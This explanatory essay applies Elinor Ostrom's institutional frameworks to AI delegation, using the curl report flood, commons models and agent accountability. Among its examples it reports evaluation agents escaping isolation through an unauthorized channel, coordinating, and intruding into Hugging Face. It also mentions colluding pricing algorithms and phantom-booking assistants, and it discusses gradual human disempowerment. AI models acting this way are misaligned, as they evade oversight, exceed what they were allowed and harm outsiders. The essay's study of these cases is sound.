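# Ostrom's institutional and social-ecological frameworks as tools for studying AI delegation

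## Ostrom's frameworks and why they are applied to AI delegation

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. In 2009 she became the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in economics. She and her colleagues at Indiana University built several frameworks. The best known are the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework, which explains outcomes by the structure of the situations in which people act, and the social-ecological system (SES) framework, a tiered list of variables describing a resource, its users and its governance. Researchers have recently begun to apply her tools to artificial intelligence, including AI delegation, in which a person or organization hands a task or decision to an AI system that acts on their behalf.

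Delegation can do harm even when every AI system works as its user intended. One example is curl, a free program that moves data for software in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. In January 2026 the project stopped paying people to report security flaws because, according to *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), it was flooded with plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports, each of which a reviewer had to disprove. The AI then improved, and in May curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that their quality had never been higher. Baltes and colleagues report that by October the invented flaws had largely disappeared, but accurate reports kept coming in bulk, often hundreds of lines long.

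So the reporters' AI systems mostly worked as intended. Fixing real flaws also makes curl safer, which makes it harder to say the reports did damage. But few people can check such reports, their time is limited, and everyone who relies on curl depends on that time. This sort of AI is individually controlled, meaning it does what its own user or operator wants, regardless of the combined effect of many such systems.

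Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that a system can match its specification perfectly, values included, and still make things worse once it acts among other systems that adapt to it. In their invented opening example, rival booking assistants reserve phantom tables until the restaurants are fully booked but half empty. They also cite pricing algorithms that learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calls this pattern "system-level alignment failure", in which individually harmless actions add up, through a shared environment, to an avoidable public harm. In its experiment, each AI agent has the private goal of keeping its own electricity on. The agents all draw on one energy reserve, and nobody tells them to preserve it.

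### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but more because these systems need people. Around 60% of US GDP goes to labor and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so firms have to attract workers and please customers. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders. Ideas need human minds to spread, and an ideology that ruins its believers tends to die out with them.

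If AI takes over the work and the thinking, that dependence weakens, even if no AI rebels. A company that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that doesn't, and states compete in the same way. The drift can occur, they write, while each AI system successfully pursues its local goals. Their nearest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes and so has less need to answer to its citizens.

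The obvious remedies may only move the problem. If a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, for example, its citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and could plausibly end in human extinction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control in everyday use of chatbots, adds that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. Such a team might outcompete people by being more efficient, even if its output no longer reflected human values.

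Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios each loss of influence leads to the next and hardly anyone fights back. Historically, people have resisted. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have already struck and bargained over AI. Institutions also differ between the United States, the European Union and China, so Jedlička expects branching paths, and perhaps a "social singularity", an abrupt social change set off by the mere expectation of very advanced AI.

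This criticism weakens the claim that disempowerment would happen smoothly more than the claim that it could happen. Jedlička grants that some paths may end in disempowerment and that the drift could continue for a long time before anything interrupted it. The machine-breakers also give Jedlička's argument limited support, since by Jedlička's own account their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered "not necessarily", because companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to shape policy and opinion. Neither paper tests its claim. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives, while Jedlička draws on historical analogy. They disagree largely about whether people who stand to lose something they share will organize in time to protect it. Ostrom studied that question for decades, in cases where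 the shared resources were smaller and changed more slowly.

### The tragedy of the commons and the groups that avoid it

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the standard pessimistic answer in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). In his example, herders share a pasture, and each keeps the whole gain from adding an animal while all of them bear the damage to the grass.

Suppose an extra animal earns its owner *b* but destroys grazing worth *c*, and *n* herders share that loss equally. Adding the animal benefits the owner but harms the group whenever *c*/*n* < *b* < *c*. For example, if there are 100 herders and the animal earns 10 but destroys grazing worth 50, the owner's share of the loss is 0.5, so the owner gains 9.5 while the group loses 40. Every herder has the same incentive to add animals, and together they ruin the pasture.

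Baltes and colleagues argue that AI-assisted contributions to software follow this pattern, with reviewers' time and expertise as the shared resource. The software case looks worse in one respect, because a herder's own cattle eventually go hungry, while a stranger who submits a report and never reviews anyone else's is hardly affected when reviewers are overloaded.

Ostrom found that people who shared a resource quite often prevented its overuse themselves, through trust, informal norms and a few formal rules that they wrote and enforced. She drew on her own fieldwork and hundreds of case studies by others, from Maine lobster fisheries to irrigation systems in Nepal. In the early 1980s most scholars had seen strict government regulation and private ownership as the only solutions, as Anderies and Janssen recall in *Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012)* (2012). In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, people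 who could not communicate overused the resource, much as theory predicted, but people who could talk did far better.

In *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (2011), Ostrom still treats Hardin's race to use up a resource as a well-supported prediction for one kind of setting, where anyone may take as much as they like and the users either cannot communicate or have no say in changing the rules. In the field, a few meetings between users usually change little, but repeated meetings help. By Ostrom's conditions, thousands of strangers with AI tools and no contact with each other are close to Hardin's herders, while a software project whose maintainers can rewrite its rules has better prospects.

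Three definitions are needed from here on.

An institution is the set of rules, norms and shared strategies that people use to organize repeated interaction. The curl project's requirements for a security report are an institution, whereas the project itself is an organization.

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and each unit someone takes leaves less for others. The typical danger is overuse. Fish in the open sea are the usual example. Reviewers' time also qualifies, because an hour spent on one report can't be spent on another, and a project that shuts out strangers also shuts out those who have found real flaws.

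It is equally hard to keep people from using a public good, but one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. When curl's maintainers fix a flaw, every user is safer, and one user's benefit doesn't reduce another's. The danger is that people use the good without contributing, so too little of it gets made. McGinnis notes in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (2020) that one case can contain several types of good. In curl's case, reviewers' time is a common-pool resource that produces a public good, secure software.

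### From the IAD framework to the SES framework

Ostrom wrote her doctoral thesis on groundwater in southern California and then spent about 15 years on other subjects, chiefly the police in American cities. In 1982 she and Larry Kiser published the first version of what became the IAD framework. She used it to study the commons in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compared long-lasting arrangements with failed ones and drew eight design principles from them. In 2004 Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom published the robustness framework, which locates a system's weak points in the links between a resource, its users, the infrastructure they share and the people who provide that infrastructure. *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005) gave the fullest account of the IAD framework, including seven types of rule.

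The SES framework followed in two articles, published in 2007 and 2009. It was developed after ecologists complained to Ostrom that the IAD framework described the social world in detail but covered all of nature with a single term, "the biophysical world". The new framework therefore has separate lists of variables for the resource system, the units that people take from it, the users, and the governance system. The 2009 article also identified ten variables that affect whether users organize themselves.

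The IAD framework begins with three sets of conditions: the physical world, the attributes of the community (such as trust or shared values) and the rules in use, which are the rules people actually follow and enforce. Together, these conditions shape the action situation, the setting in which participants choose actions and interact. Their interactions produce outcomes that bring them costs and benefits, and people judge these outcomes by criteria such as efficiency, fairness and sustainability. The outcomes then affect the action situation and the three sets of conditions, because people learn from results and sometimes change the rules.

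The following reading of the curl case is only an illustration of the IAD framework, which Baltes and colleagues do not use. The physical condition is that a report takes minutes to generate but needs an expert to check. The community includes maintainers who feel bound to take every plausible warning seriously. One rule in 2025 was that valid reports earned money. In the action situation, people decided whether to send a report, and reviewers decided how much time to give it. The outcome was a flood of reports that the maintainers judged intolerable, so they dropped the payments. The framework treats this change as feedback from outcomes to rules.

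### Frameworks, theories and models

That account did not include a prediction of what would happen once the payments stopped. Ostrom insisted on distinguishing frameworks, theories and models. A framework identifies the elements that an analyst should look at and their general relationships. A theory adds assumptions about which elements matter and how strongly, so it can be used to explain and predict. A model makes those assumptions precise for a few variables, so that analysts can derive exact consequences. Many theories fit inside one framework, including game theory and transaction cost theory, and many models fit most theories. McGinnis says researchers must add their own theories or models to the SES framework to get any particular causal path out of it.

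The IAD framework accommodates two competing theories of why people send reports to curl equally well, because both concern costs and benefits. The theory that people do it for money predicts fewer reports after January 2026. The other theory, that they do it for reputation and because AI has made it take almost no effort, predicts no such fall. By May, reports were coming in at twice the 2025 rate. That counts against the first theory, though not decisively, because the tools improved during the same months.

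A model would add numbers. If 1.2 reports arrive each day and the team can clear 1.0 (these figures are also invented), the backlog grows by 0.2 a day and reaches 20 after 100 days. A researcher could then calculate whether shorter reports or an extra reviewer would stop the growth. The framework only directs attention to the reviewers' capacity, but that is useful because anyone studying a single user and a single AI system would miss it.

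### The eight design principles

Unlike the frameworks, the design principles are findings. Ostrom used the IAD framework to compare cases and saw that certain features recurred where people had sustained a common-pool resource for a long time. Baltes and colleagues have translated all eight principles into proposals for software projects that receive AI-assisted work.

| Principle | Among users of a natural resource | Proposal by Baltes and colleagues |
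| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends | Projects state what evidence a contribution must include before anyone reviews it |
| 2. Fit with local conditions | Limits on use suit the place, and benefits match what users put in | Riskier changes to the code need more tests and explanation |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Contributors and reviewers set the evidence requirements together |
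| 4. Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to users | Software tools show reviewers the evidence next to the change |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow | Maintainers first return incomplete work, then restrict repeat offenders |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A designated person rules on contested rejections |
| 7. Right to organize | Outside authorities let users make their own rules | Platforms and employers support the project's rules |
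| 8. Nested enterprises | Local arrangements sit inside larger ones | Projects take their evidence to toolmakers, employers and educators |

The eight principles are claims about the world, so other researchers have been able to test them against new cases. A framework is not true or false in that way, only more or less useful. McGinnis prefers to call the principles "good practices" because a lasting arrangement need not have all eight, though its prospects tend to improve with each one. The principles also come from common-pool resources, which limits where they apply. Reviewers' hours fit that category fairly well. Citizens' influence over their government, which Kulveit and colleagues fear for, is not a stock from which people draw units, so the principles may not protect it. Even for software, the right-hand column lists proposals rather than results, and Baltes and colleagues ask projects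 to measure review effort and defects before and after adopting them.

Of the recent applications, their article comes closest to AI delegation. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026) uses the seven types of rule to classify how three open-source deep-learning communities govern themselves, so it concerns the people who build AI more than the people who delegate work to it. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies Ostrom's way of breaking rules into parts to the governance of AI agents. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) uses the IAD framework for a similar purpose, but warns that theories about human groups can only be a starting point. AI agents that look separate may run on the same underlying model and make the same errors. Something similar has already happened on the Linux kernel's security list, where different people using the same AI tools repeatedly reported the same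 bugs.

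## How delegated work can exhaust a shared resource in an action situation

In an action situation like curl's, each sender decides how many reports to submit, but the result also depends on everyone else's reports and on how much time the reviewers have. Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, uses the same seven parts to describe every action situation, from markets to treaty negotiations. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented reviewing pool that could belong to a journal or a software project.

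| Part | Definition | In the reviewing pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | The people or organizations making decisions | 100 contributors and the reviewers |
| Positions | The roles they hold, which determine what they may do | Contributor, reviewer |
| Actions | What someone in a position can choose, including doing nothing | Contributors submit any number of items |
| Information | What participants know about the situation and each other's moves | Contributors know the pool's capacity but not how much others are sending |
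| Control | How far a participant's action determines the outcome | Contributors choose how much to send but not whether it gets reviewed |
| Potential outcomes | The results that the actions could bring about | Items get a review or go unread |
| Costs and benefits | Rewards and penalties attached to actions and outcomes | Preparing an item takes effort, and a review is worth something to the sender |

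Ostrom separates participants from positions because one person can hold several positions, as when a journal's authors also review for it. Here the 100 contributors are people directing their own tools. Whether an AI system could be a participant is a harder question. Ostrom also separates physical results from the rewards attached to them. When curl stopped paying for reports, the rewards changed, but a report still took as long to check.

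### Turning a situation into a game

A formal game is an action situation in which the analyst has fixed every part. In Ostrom's Snatch Game, one household has ten chickens and another has ten sacks of potatoes. Household 1 can keep its chickens or offer to swap five of them for five sacks. If it makes the offer, Household 2 can refuse, swap, or snatch the five chickens. Each household gets a payoff of 10 if both keep what they have and 15 if they swap. If Household 2 snatches the chickens, it gets 20 and Household 1 gets 5. Household 1 expects this, so it makes no offer, and each household gets 10 instead of 15.

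That description specifies who the players are, who moves first, what each player can do and know, how their moves combine, and what each outcome is worth. Changing one part can change the prediction. If Household 2 were too weak to snatch, its best reply to an offer would be to swap, so Household 1 would make the offer.

Fixing everything is practical only in simple cases. Chess has 400 branches after each player has made one move, and Ostrom cites an estimate of 10¹²⁰ possible moves in total. McGinnis (2011), in *Networks of Adjacent Action Situations in Polycentric Governance*, notes that players in a game have to optimize relentlessly, whereas participants in an action situation have limited powers of reasoning, follow norms and can change the rules. Some of Ostrom's colleagues thought it was a mistake to give up the simplicity of games for this. That simplicity is useful at first for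 studying the reviewing pool, because the question is only what happens to a queue when the work takes less effort and nothing else changes.

### The reviewing pool before and after AI

*'Team-in-the-loop'* is one of the published applications of the IAD framework to AI, but it maps rules.

 That 2023 paper sorts the rules that teams actually follow into Ostrom's seven types. The model below is invented, numbers included.

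There are *N* = 100 contributors, and the pool can review *K* = 200 items a month. A review is worth *v* = 10 to the sender, and preparing an item costs *c*. Each contributor submits *x* items, and the total is *X*. If *X* exceeds *K*, the reviewers choose at random, so each item has a *K*/*X* chance of a review. A contributor's expected payoff is then

*vxK*/*X* − *cx*

Sending one more item wins the contributor a larger share of the reviews, but it also lengthens the queue for their other items. They stop adding items when the extra gain equals the extra cost:

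*vK*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = *c*

All contributors are alike, so in the symmetric equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own number alone, *x* = *X*/*N*. Substituting this gives

*X* = *vK*(*N* − 1)/(*Nc*)

The formula applies when it gives a total above *K*, which here happens when *c* is below 9.9. Suppose AI cuts the cost of preparing an item from 8 to 1.

| Per month | Before AI (*c* = 8) | After AI (*c* = 1) |
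| --- | --- | --- |
| Total submissions | 247.5 | 1,980 |
| Submissions per contributor | 2.475 | 19.8 |
| Chance of a review | 81% | 10% |
| Items reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Total cost of preparation | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Surplus at equilibrium | 20 | 20 |
| Attainable surplus | 400 | 1,800 |

(The fractions are averages over many months.) The surplus is the value of the reviews minus the cost of preparing all the items, including those that nobody reads. When AI cut the cost of preparing an item to an eighth, contributors responded by preparing eight times as many. The 200 reviews are worth 2,000, which leaves contributors a total surplus of 20, or 0.20 each. If they had prepared only the 200 items that the pool could review, the surplus would have been 200 × (10 − 1) = 1,800.

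Economists call this structure a Tullock contest, in which people spend resources competing for shares of a fixed prize. The structure also explains why nobody holds back. If only one contributor had the AI, that person would send about 219 items a month and earn about 1,532, while the others would nearly stop submitting. Once everyone has the AI, each earns 0.20 again, and anyone who gave it up would do best to send nothing.

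### Quotas and fees

A quota of two items each would bring the total down to 200. Every item would get a review, each contributor would earn 18, and together they would earn the full 1,800. But enforcing the quota requires identifying each contributor. If each contributor opened ten accounts, the quota would allow them 20 items each, more than the 19.8 they want to send.

A fee of 8.9 per item also works. It raises the sender's cost to 9.9, at which the formula gives 200 submissions. This recovers the 1,800, with 1,780 going to whoever receives the fees and 20 to the contributors. The pool could use the fees to pay reviewers. The fee needs to be set carefully, because nobody submits anything if it is above 9. Setting it too low does less harm, because a fee of 7 would still reduce submissions to 247.5 and recover 1,752.5.

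Somebody has to receive the fee that the sender pays. Suppose the pool instead demanded paperwork that took effort worth 7 to the sender. Submissions would again fall to 247.5, but nobody would receive anything from that effort, so the surplus would still be 20. This is a reason for caution about the proposal by Baltes and colleagues that contributors supply evidence before anyone reviews their work. Requiring evidence could well be worthwhile if it makes reviewing faster, but if it only makes submitting harder, it would shorten the queue without making contributors better off. AI might also learn to produce the evidence with little effort.

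Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a close parallel in which an organization gives its AI agents a shared daily allowance for calling an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, so the allowance runs out early and every agent stalls, including those that used little. They argue that voluntary restraint won't solve such problems between organizations, because organizations that hold back lose out to those that don't. They recommend building pricing, quotas or rationing into the shared system, along with automatic slowdowns when total use gets too high.

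### What the model leaves out

Ostrom warned that analysts can misuse models by applying them to situations that don't closely fit the models' assumptions. The model here assumes identical contributors who choose once, without talking, and care only about their own payoff. It also treats all items as equally good and leaves out any benefit to people other than the sender. That omission is wrong for curl, since a valid report helps every user.

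The most important assumption may be that contributors never run out of things to submit. If nobody had more than five items a month worth submitting, the total would stop at 500 and the surplus would be 1,500, so AI would have left everyone much better off. The harm therefore depends partly on whether AI also supplies the ideas for submissions. With curl it does, because the tools find the flaws as well as write them up.

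Other omissions make the model too optimistic. So far it has assumed that reviewers do the same work in both cases and that unreviewed items take none of their time. Suppose instead that opening and sorting an item takes 5% as long as reviewing it. Contributors would then send 1,320 items, sorting them would use a third of the pool's capacity, and only 134 would be reviewed.

Reviewers may also quit. Because *X* is proportional to *K*, losing half the capacity would halve submissions to 990, so the remaining reviewers would still face 9.9 submissions for every available review. Suppose that 5% of reviewers leave in any month when submissions exceed twice the capacity. Before AI the ratio was about 1.2, so nobody left. After AI it stays at 9.9, and within a year capacity falls from 200 to about 108 and the attainable surplus from 1,800 to about 973. The contributors are then using up review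 capacity as well as wasting their own effort.

Hiring doesn't fix this either. Doubling capacity to 400 would double submissions to 3,960, and the chance of a review would stay at 10%. More reviews would get done, which matters if other people benefit from them, but the contributors' own surplus would rise only from 20 to 40.

### Adjacent action situations

The model takes *K*, *v*, *c* and *N* as given, but factors outside the model determine all four. McGinnis calls one action situation adjacent to another when its outcome directly influences one or more of the other's working parts. In the pool, the total that contributors submit sets the workload in the review situation. The review situation in turn affects a third, the training of reviewers. Novices may learn to judge work by preparing it themselves and by reading detailed comments on it. If they delegate the preparation and overworked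 reviewers write shorter comments, fewer novices will become able to review, and some years later *K* will be lower.

McGinnis also suggests treating variables as "pointers" to the situations that set their values, where people might be able to change them. In the pool, *c* points to the market for AI tools, *v* to the employers who reward reviewed work, and *N* to whoever registers accounts. For example, an employer who stopped counting publications might shorten the queue without dealing with the pool.

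To find the relevant situations, McGinnis lists the tasks that any governance system must carry out, such as producing something, paying for it, making rules, monitoring and settling disputes. The analyst then notes who takes part in each task and merges tasks that the same people carry out together. In Maine's lobster fishery, local groups known as harbor gangs decide who may set traps near the shore, watch for intruders and cut the intruders' traps. McGinnis therefore treats fishing, monitoring and punishment as one situation, linked to others such as the lobster market and the state legislature. The fishers have some part in every task, whereas the communities that Swedish development aid is supposed to benefit have little say in choosing or financing projects. The reviewing pool looks more like the aid case, because contributors and reviewers have little influence over the price of AI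 or what employers reward.

Which situation to put at the center depends on the question. In Ostrom's example of bridge, an analyst studying how partners communicate while bidding would count four participants, but an analyst explaining the score would count two teams. For AI delegation, a study of one user with one assistant would correctly find that AI saves a contributor 7 per item, or about 17 a month at the old rate of submission, but the gain would be zero once everyone had the tool. Studying all 100 contributors together explains why the saving disappears, but still treats the supply of reviewers as fixed. The analyst must also include training to see why that supply might shrink.

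Each addition also gives the analyst more to measure, and the analyst has to stop adding at some point. McGinnis concedes that it isn't obvious how to measure such a network in practice, and that the idea needs much more work before it becomes a practical tool for diagnosing policy problems.

### From written rules to games by computer

Working out a game by hand gets harder as the number of rules grows. *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework* (Montes, Osman and Sierra, 2022) automates part of this work with the Action Situation Language. The user describes the participants, the physical setting and the rules in a form a computer can read. A program then builds an extensive-form game, a tree whose branches are the possible moves and whose endings are the outcomes.

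The language has four types of rule. Boundary rules determine who takes part, position rules assign roles, choice rules define what each role can do, and control rules define what follows from those actions, with probabilities if necessary. Every rule has a priority. Rules describing what is physically possible have priority 0, and regulations with higher numbers override them. The pool's quota could be a choice rule of priority 1 that removes the option to submit from anyone who has already sent two items that month. The fee would be a control rule that deducts 8.9 per submission. Running the program with and without a rule shows how the rule changes the predicted outcome.

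Montes and colleagues model two fishers choosing between a good fishing spot and a poorer one. Without regulations, they predict a fight about half the time. If the first to arrive has the right to the spot, the fights stop, but both fishers still race for the better one. If one fisher, picked at random, may claim a spot by announcing it in advance, that fisher claims the better spot and goes there, and the other goes straight to the poorer one.

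Adding a rule doesn't always help. In another example, a monitor can punish a cheat at some loss to itself, and a second monitor can punish the first for failing to act. With the payoffs that Montes and colleagues used, adding the second monitor changed nothing, because neither monitor found punishment worthwhile.

None of these examples involves AI delegation, and the reviewing pool would be hard to model in the language. The language has no rules about information beyond letting participants move simultaneously. Participants and their roles are fixed at the start, so a reviewer couldn't resign halfway through. It can't yet link situations, so submission couldn't be connected to training. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of participants. If each of 100 contributors could send from 0 to 20 items, a single month would have about 10¹³² combinations of choices, more than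 the estimate for chess. The algebra above avoided this only by assuming that all contributors were alike.

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) examines a method that may work better for large and varied groups. The method estimates a game's payoffs by simulating many agents, then searches for equilibria in the estimated game. A model of the reviewing pool built this way could include contributors who differ in skill, cost and number of ideas, but its results would depend on how closely the simulated contributors behaved like real ones.

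## Whether an AI agent is a participant, a tool or part of the rules

Suppose one of the reviewing pool's 100 contributors tells an AI agent to get as much work reviewed as possible, then stops paying attention. The agent now decides how many items to send and how to respond to rejections. An analyst could still call the agent a tool, count it as a participant, or treat it as part of the rules under which everyone else acts.

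### The case for each classification

The tool view fits the framework's foundations best. McGinnis describes institutional analysis as grounded in methodological individualism, the presumption that we best understand institutions as things individual people built, alone or together. In her 2011 overview, Ostrom describes an actor by the resources they bring, what they value, how they get and use information, and how they choose. Tools mostly change the resources. A chainsaw lets a forester cut more trees but doesn't add a second forester, and AI that reduces the effort of preparing an item from 8 to 1 doesn't change who wants the review. This view also keeps responsibility with someone who can answer for the result. Its weakness is that the user may no longer choose the actions. For example, someone who tells an agent to find a good price may never learn what it promised the seller.

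The participant view fits Ostrom's definition better, because an AI agent can hold a position and choose among actions. A participant can also be an organization. Ostrom (2005) treats a company, for example, as if it were one individual, linked to further situations inside the company.

AI agents are only partly comparable to companies, though. Ostrom follows the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who wrote that a corporate actor's staff do its work and that their employment contracts are supposed to neutralize their private preferences. An AI agent looks more like the staff than the company. Ostrom also reserved the word "action" for behavior to which the actor attaches a "subjective and instrumental meaning". An agent that compares offers plausibly attaches an instrumental meaning to its behavior, but whether it attaches a subjective one is open to dispute. Researchers model an oil company's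 behavior without asking whether the company has experiences, but its behavior means something to the people inside it.

Methodological individualism doesn't settle how to classify an AI agent either. McGinnis notes that people create corporate actors in higher-level action situations. AI agents also come from such situations, since people train them in one and instruct them in another. An analyst can therefore count an agent as a participant and still trace it back to human choices.

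The third view treats an AI agent as part of the rules, because that is how other people encounter it. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that algorithms are institutions because they supply rules that structure interaction, shape how people interpret it and influence who gets what. For example, someone whose post is blocked by a forum's filter experiences the filter as a rule. One objection is that a filter nobody can disobey works more like a fence, since people can break rules, which is why Ostrom's communities need monitors and penalties. On this reading, the institution is the forum owners' decision to use the filter, and the software is part of the physical conditions.

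Almeida and colleagues think that AI agents increasingly act as institutions and actors at once. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, offer a more practical way to separate agents from their owners. To belong to a society in its own right, an agent must, among other things, be able to pursue its own or its user's objective against the interests of others, and it must make most of the decisions itself. Trading programs that rigidly carry out a company's strategy don't make most of the decisions, so a stock exchange full of them is a society of companies. Planner, executor and reviewer agents that write code together can't pursue objectives against the interests of others, so the whole team counts as one unit.

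### Four cases

An AI agent that chooses actions can be treated as a participant when predicting one round of a game. But Ostrom's explanations of lasting cooperation also rely on people who suffer from penalties, learn from results, bear some of the harm from overuse and can help change the rules. The table covers each of these conditions in four invented cases.

| Case | Whom can others penalize? | Who learns? | Who bears the costs? | Who may help change the rules? |
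| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text autocompleter | The writer | The writer, and the vendor if it collects data | The writer and readers | The writer |
| Agent negotiating purchases | The user, who can lose money or an account | The user, and the agent if it keeps records | The user and sellers | Users and sellers, if the marketplace lets them |
| Agent moderating a forum | The forum's owners | The owners, if members complain | Members whose posts it wrongly removes | The owners, and members if the owners let them |
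| Agent delegating to other agents | The operator of each agent | Operators, and agents that keep records | The user and outsiders | Operators, while the first agent sets working rules for the rest |

Autocomplete software is a tool, because the writer sees each suggestion and accepts or rejects it. An analysis therefore loses little by leaving the software off the list of participants. If millions of writers accept the same phrases, the analyst can record that as an outcome of their choices.

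The purchasing agent is harder to place. Ostrom lets analysts ignore the situations inside an organization when its interests are clear and an internal challenge is unlikely to change its strategy. By the same test, a user and an agent can count as one buyer if the agent reliably does what the user would want. But suppose a seller asks 80 and would accept 60, and the agent takes the first offer within budget because its developer rewarded it for finishing quickly. An analyst who treats the two as one buyer would attribute the extra 20 to weak bargaining and perhaps suggest better information about sellers, while one who examines the user and agent separately would suggest changing the agent.

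The AI forum moderator is both a participant and part of the rules. When it removes a post, it acts as a participant in the position of moderator. But if it applies a vague instruction such as "no low-effort posts" thousands of times, members learn from the pattern of removals what they may write, so the pattern functions as a rule. Members who think the pattern is unfair can't shame the agent or vote it out, as they could a human moderator, so they have to take their complaint to the owners. The owners therefore hold the accountable position, even if they never read the forum.

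When an agent delegates, whether the other agents count as separate participants depends largely on whom they serve. Under Lee and colleagues' test, a travel assistant that has its own helpers search for flights and hotels is one unit with them. If one helper belongs to an airline and promotes its flights, the airline is another participant.

An analyst sometimes has to consider agents separately from their operator, even when they all have the same one. Petter Törnberg opens *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* with an incident from July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorized channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation.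 Counting OpenAI as the only participant identifies who must answer for the intrusion, but it can't explain how the agents organized it. Explaining that requires treating the agents as participants in a situation inside the company.

The participant whom others hold responsible can differ from the unit that best predicts behavior. Analysts of AI delegation will often need both, and should state which they are using.

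### How many decision-makers there are

If 10,000 people each use an agent that runs on one of three models, treating each agent as an independent decision-maker gives 10,000 decision-makers. But agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared which of 50 questions each agent got wrong. Ten agents on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the market figure's margin of error, but the nine extra agents clearly didn't help much. Mixing models helped a little by lowering the correlation between agents' errors from 0.68 to 0.40, which made ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

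The usual formula for this effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the 10,000 users divide equally among three models, and the correlations are the same as in that study, the average correlation is about 0.49 and the effective number is about 2. Recruiting another 10,000 users would hardly change it.

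This is a rough illustration, and it applies only when the agents all face the same question. Users who want different things will give their agents different tasks. The measured correlation also depends on what counts as independence, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If all the questions were equally hard and the models' answers were independent, both would be right or both wrong 58% of the time. But if half the questions are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 45%, that figure would rise to about 70% even if the models shared no flaw. Human forecasters also find the same questions hard, so a fair comparison would measure the correlation among them too.

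Shared errors still matter when several agents check each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents on one model can all fail on the same input, and that different models often have overlapping training data. Similarity is also a weakness when people would do better by spreading out, as when they choose among crowded restaurants. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models were very good at converging on an obvious answer but comparatively poor at keeping their choices different when that helped.

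However, whether sameness does harm depends on the setting. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which focuses on hiring, questions the claim that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting the same people out of every job.

Ostrom also borrows Scharpf's distinction between actors who behave similarly and actors who work as a team. Analysts speak of "the urban voter" because a sample of such voters helps to predict the rest, but urban voters don't act together. Likewise, agents running on one model are correlated but aren't a team, because each works for its own user. This changes the predictions for the reviewing pool.

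| Who decides how much to send, after AI | Total submissions | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 contributors, each through an agent serving only that person | 1,980 | 20 |
| 3 vendors, each maximizing the joint payoff of a third of the contributors | 1,333 | 667 |
| 1 vendor, maximizing the joint payoff of all contributors | 200 | 1,800 |

The first row applies even if all 100 contributors use the same model. The right number of participants for analyzing incentives is still 100, even if the number for analyzing errors is closer to 2. An analyst who saw three models and counted three participants would predict far more restraint than individually controlled AI provides.

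### Copies and reputation

Human groups often sustain cooperation because people remember who cheated. Suppose someone gains 5 by cheating but loses 2 in every later round because others stop dealing with them. After three later rounds, the cheater is worse off. An operator could avoid those losses by retiring the agent that cheated and starting a copy under a new name. Törnberg argues that copying, replacement and changing identities weaken reputation in this way and make obligations and penalties harder to enforce.

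Törnberg therefore wants to hold identifiable people or organizations accountable for the agents they operate, using records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. This is part of a longer argument that designing institutions should become a subject of AI research in its own right. Törnberg proposes seven principles: reciprocal contributions, authority that others can contest, separation of functions, independent perspectives, criticism and correction, human direction, and revision of the rules in light of experience.

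The first principle leads to a proposal that fits the reviewing pool closely. Operators would earn credits by providing adequate reviews and spend them when they submit work, in proportion to how much evaluation it needs. The effort of earning a credit would produce reviews that the pool needs, unlike the useless paperwork in the earlier model. Törnberg acknowledges that operators could respond with superficial reviews or trade favors. The reviews might themselves need to be reviewed. If agents write them, correlated errors are also a problem. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording their judgments before they see each other's.

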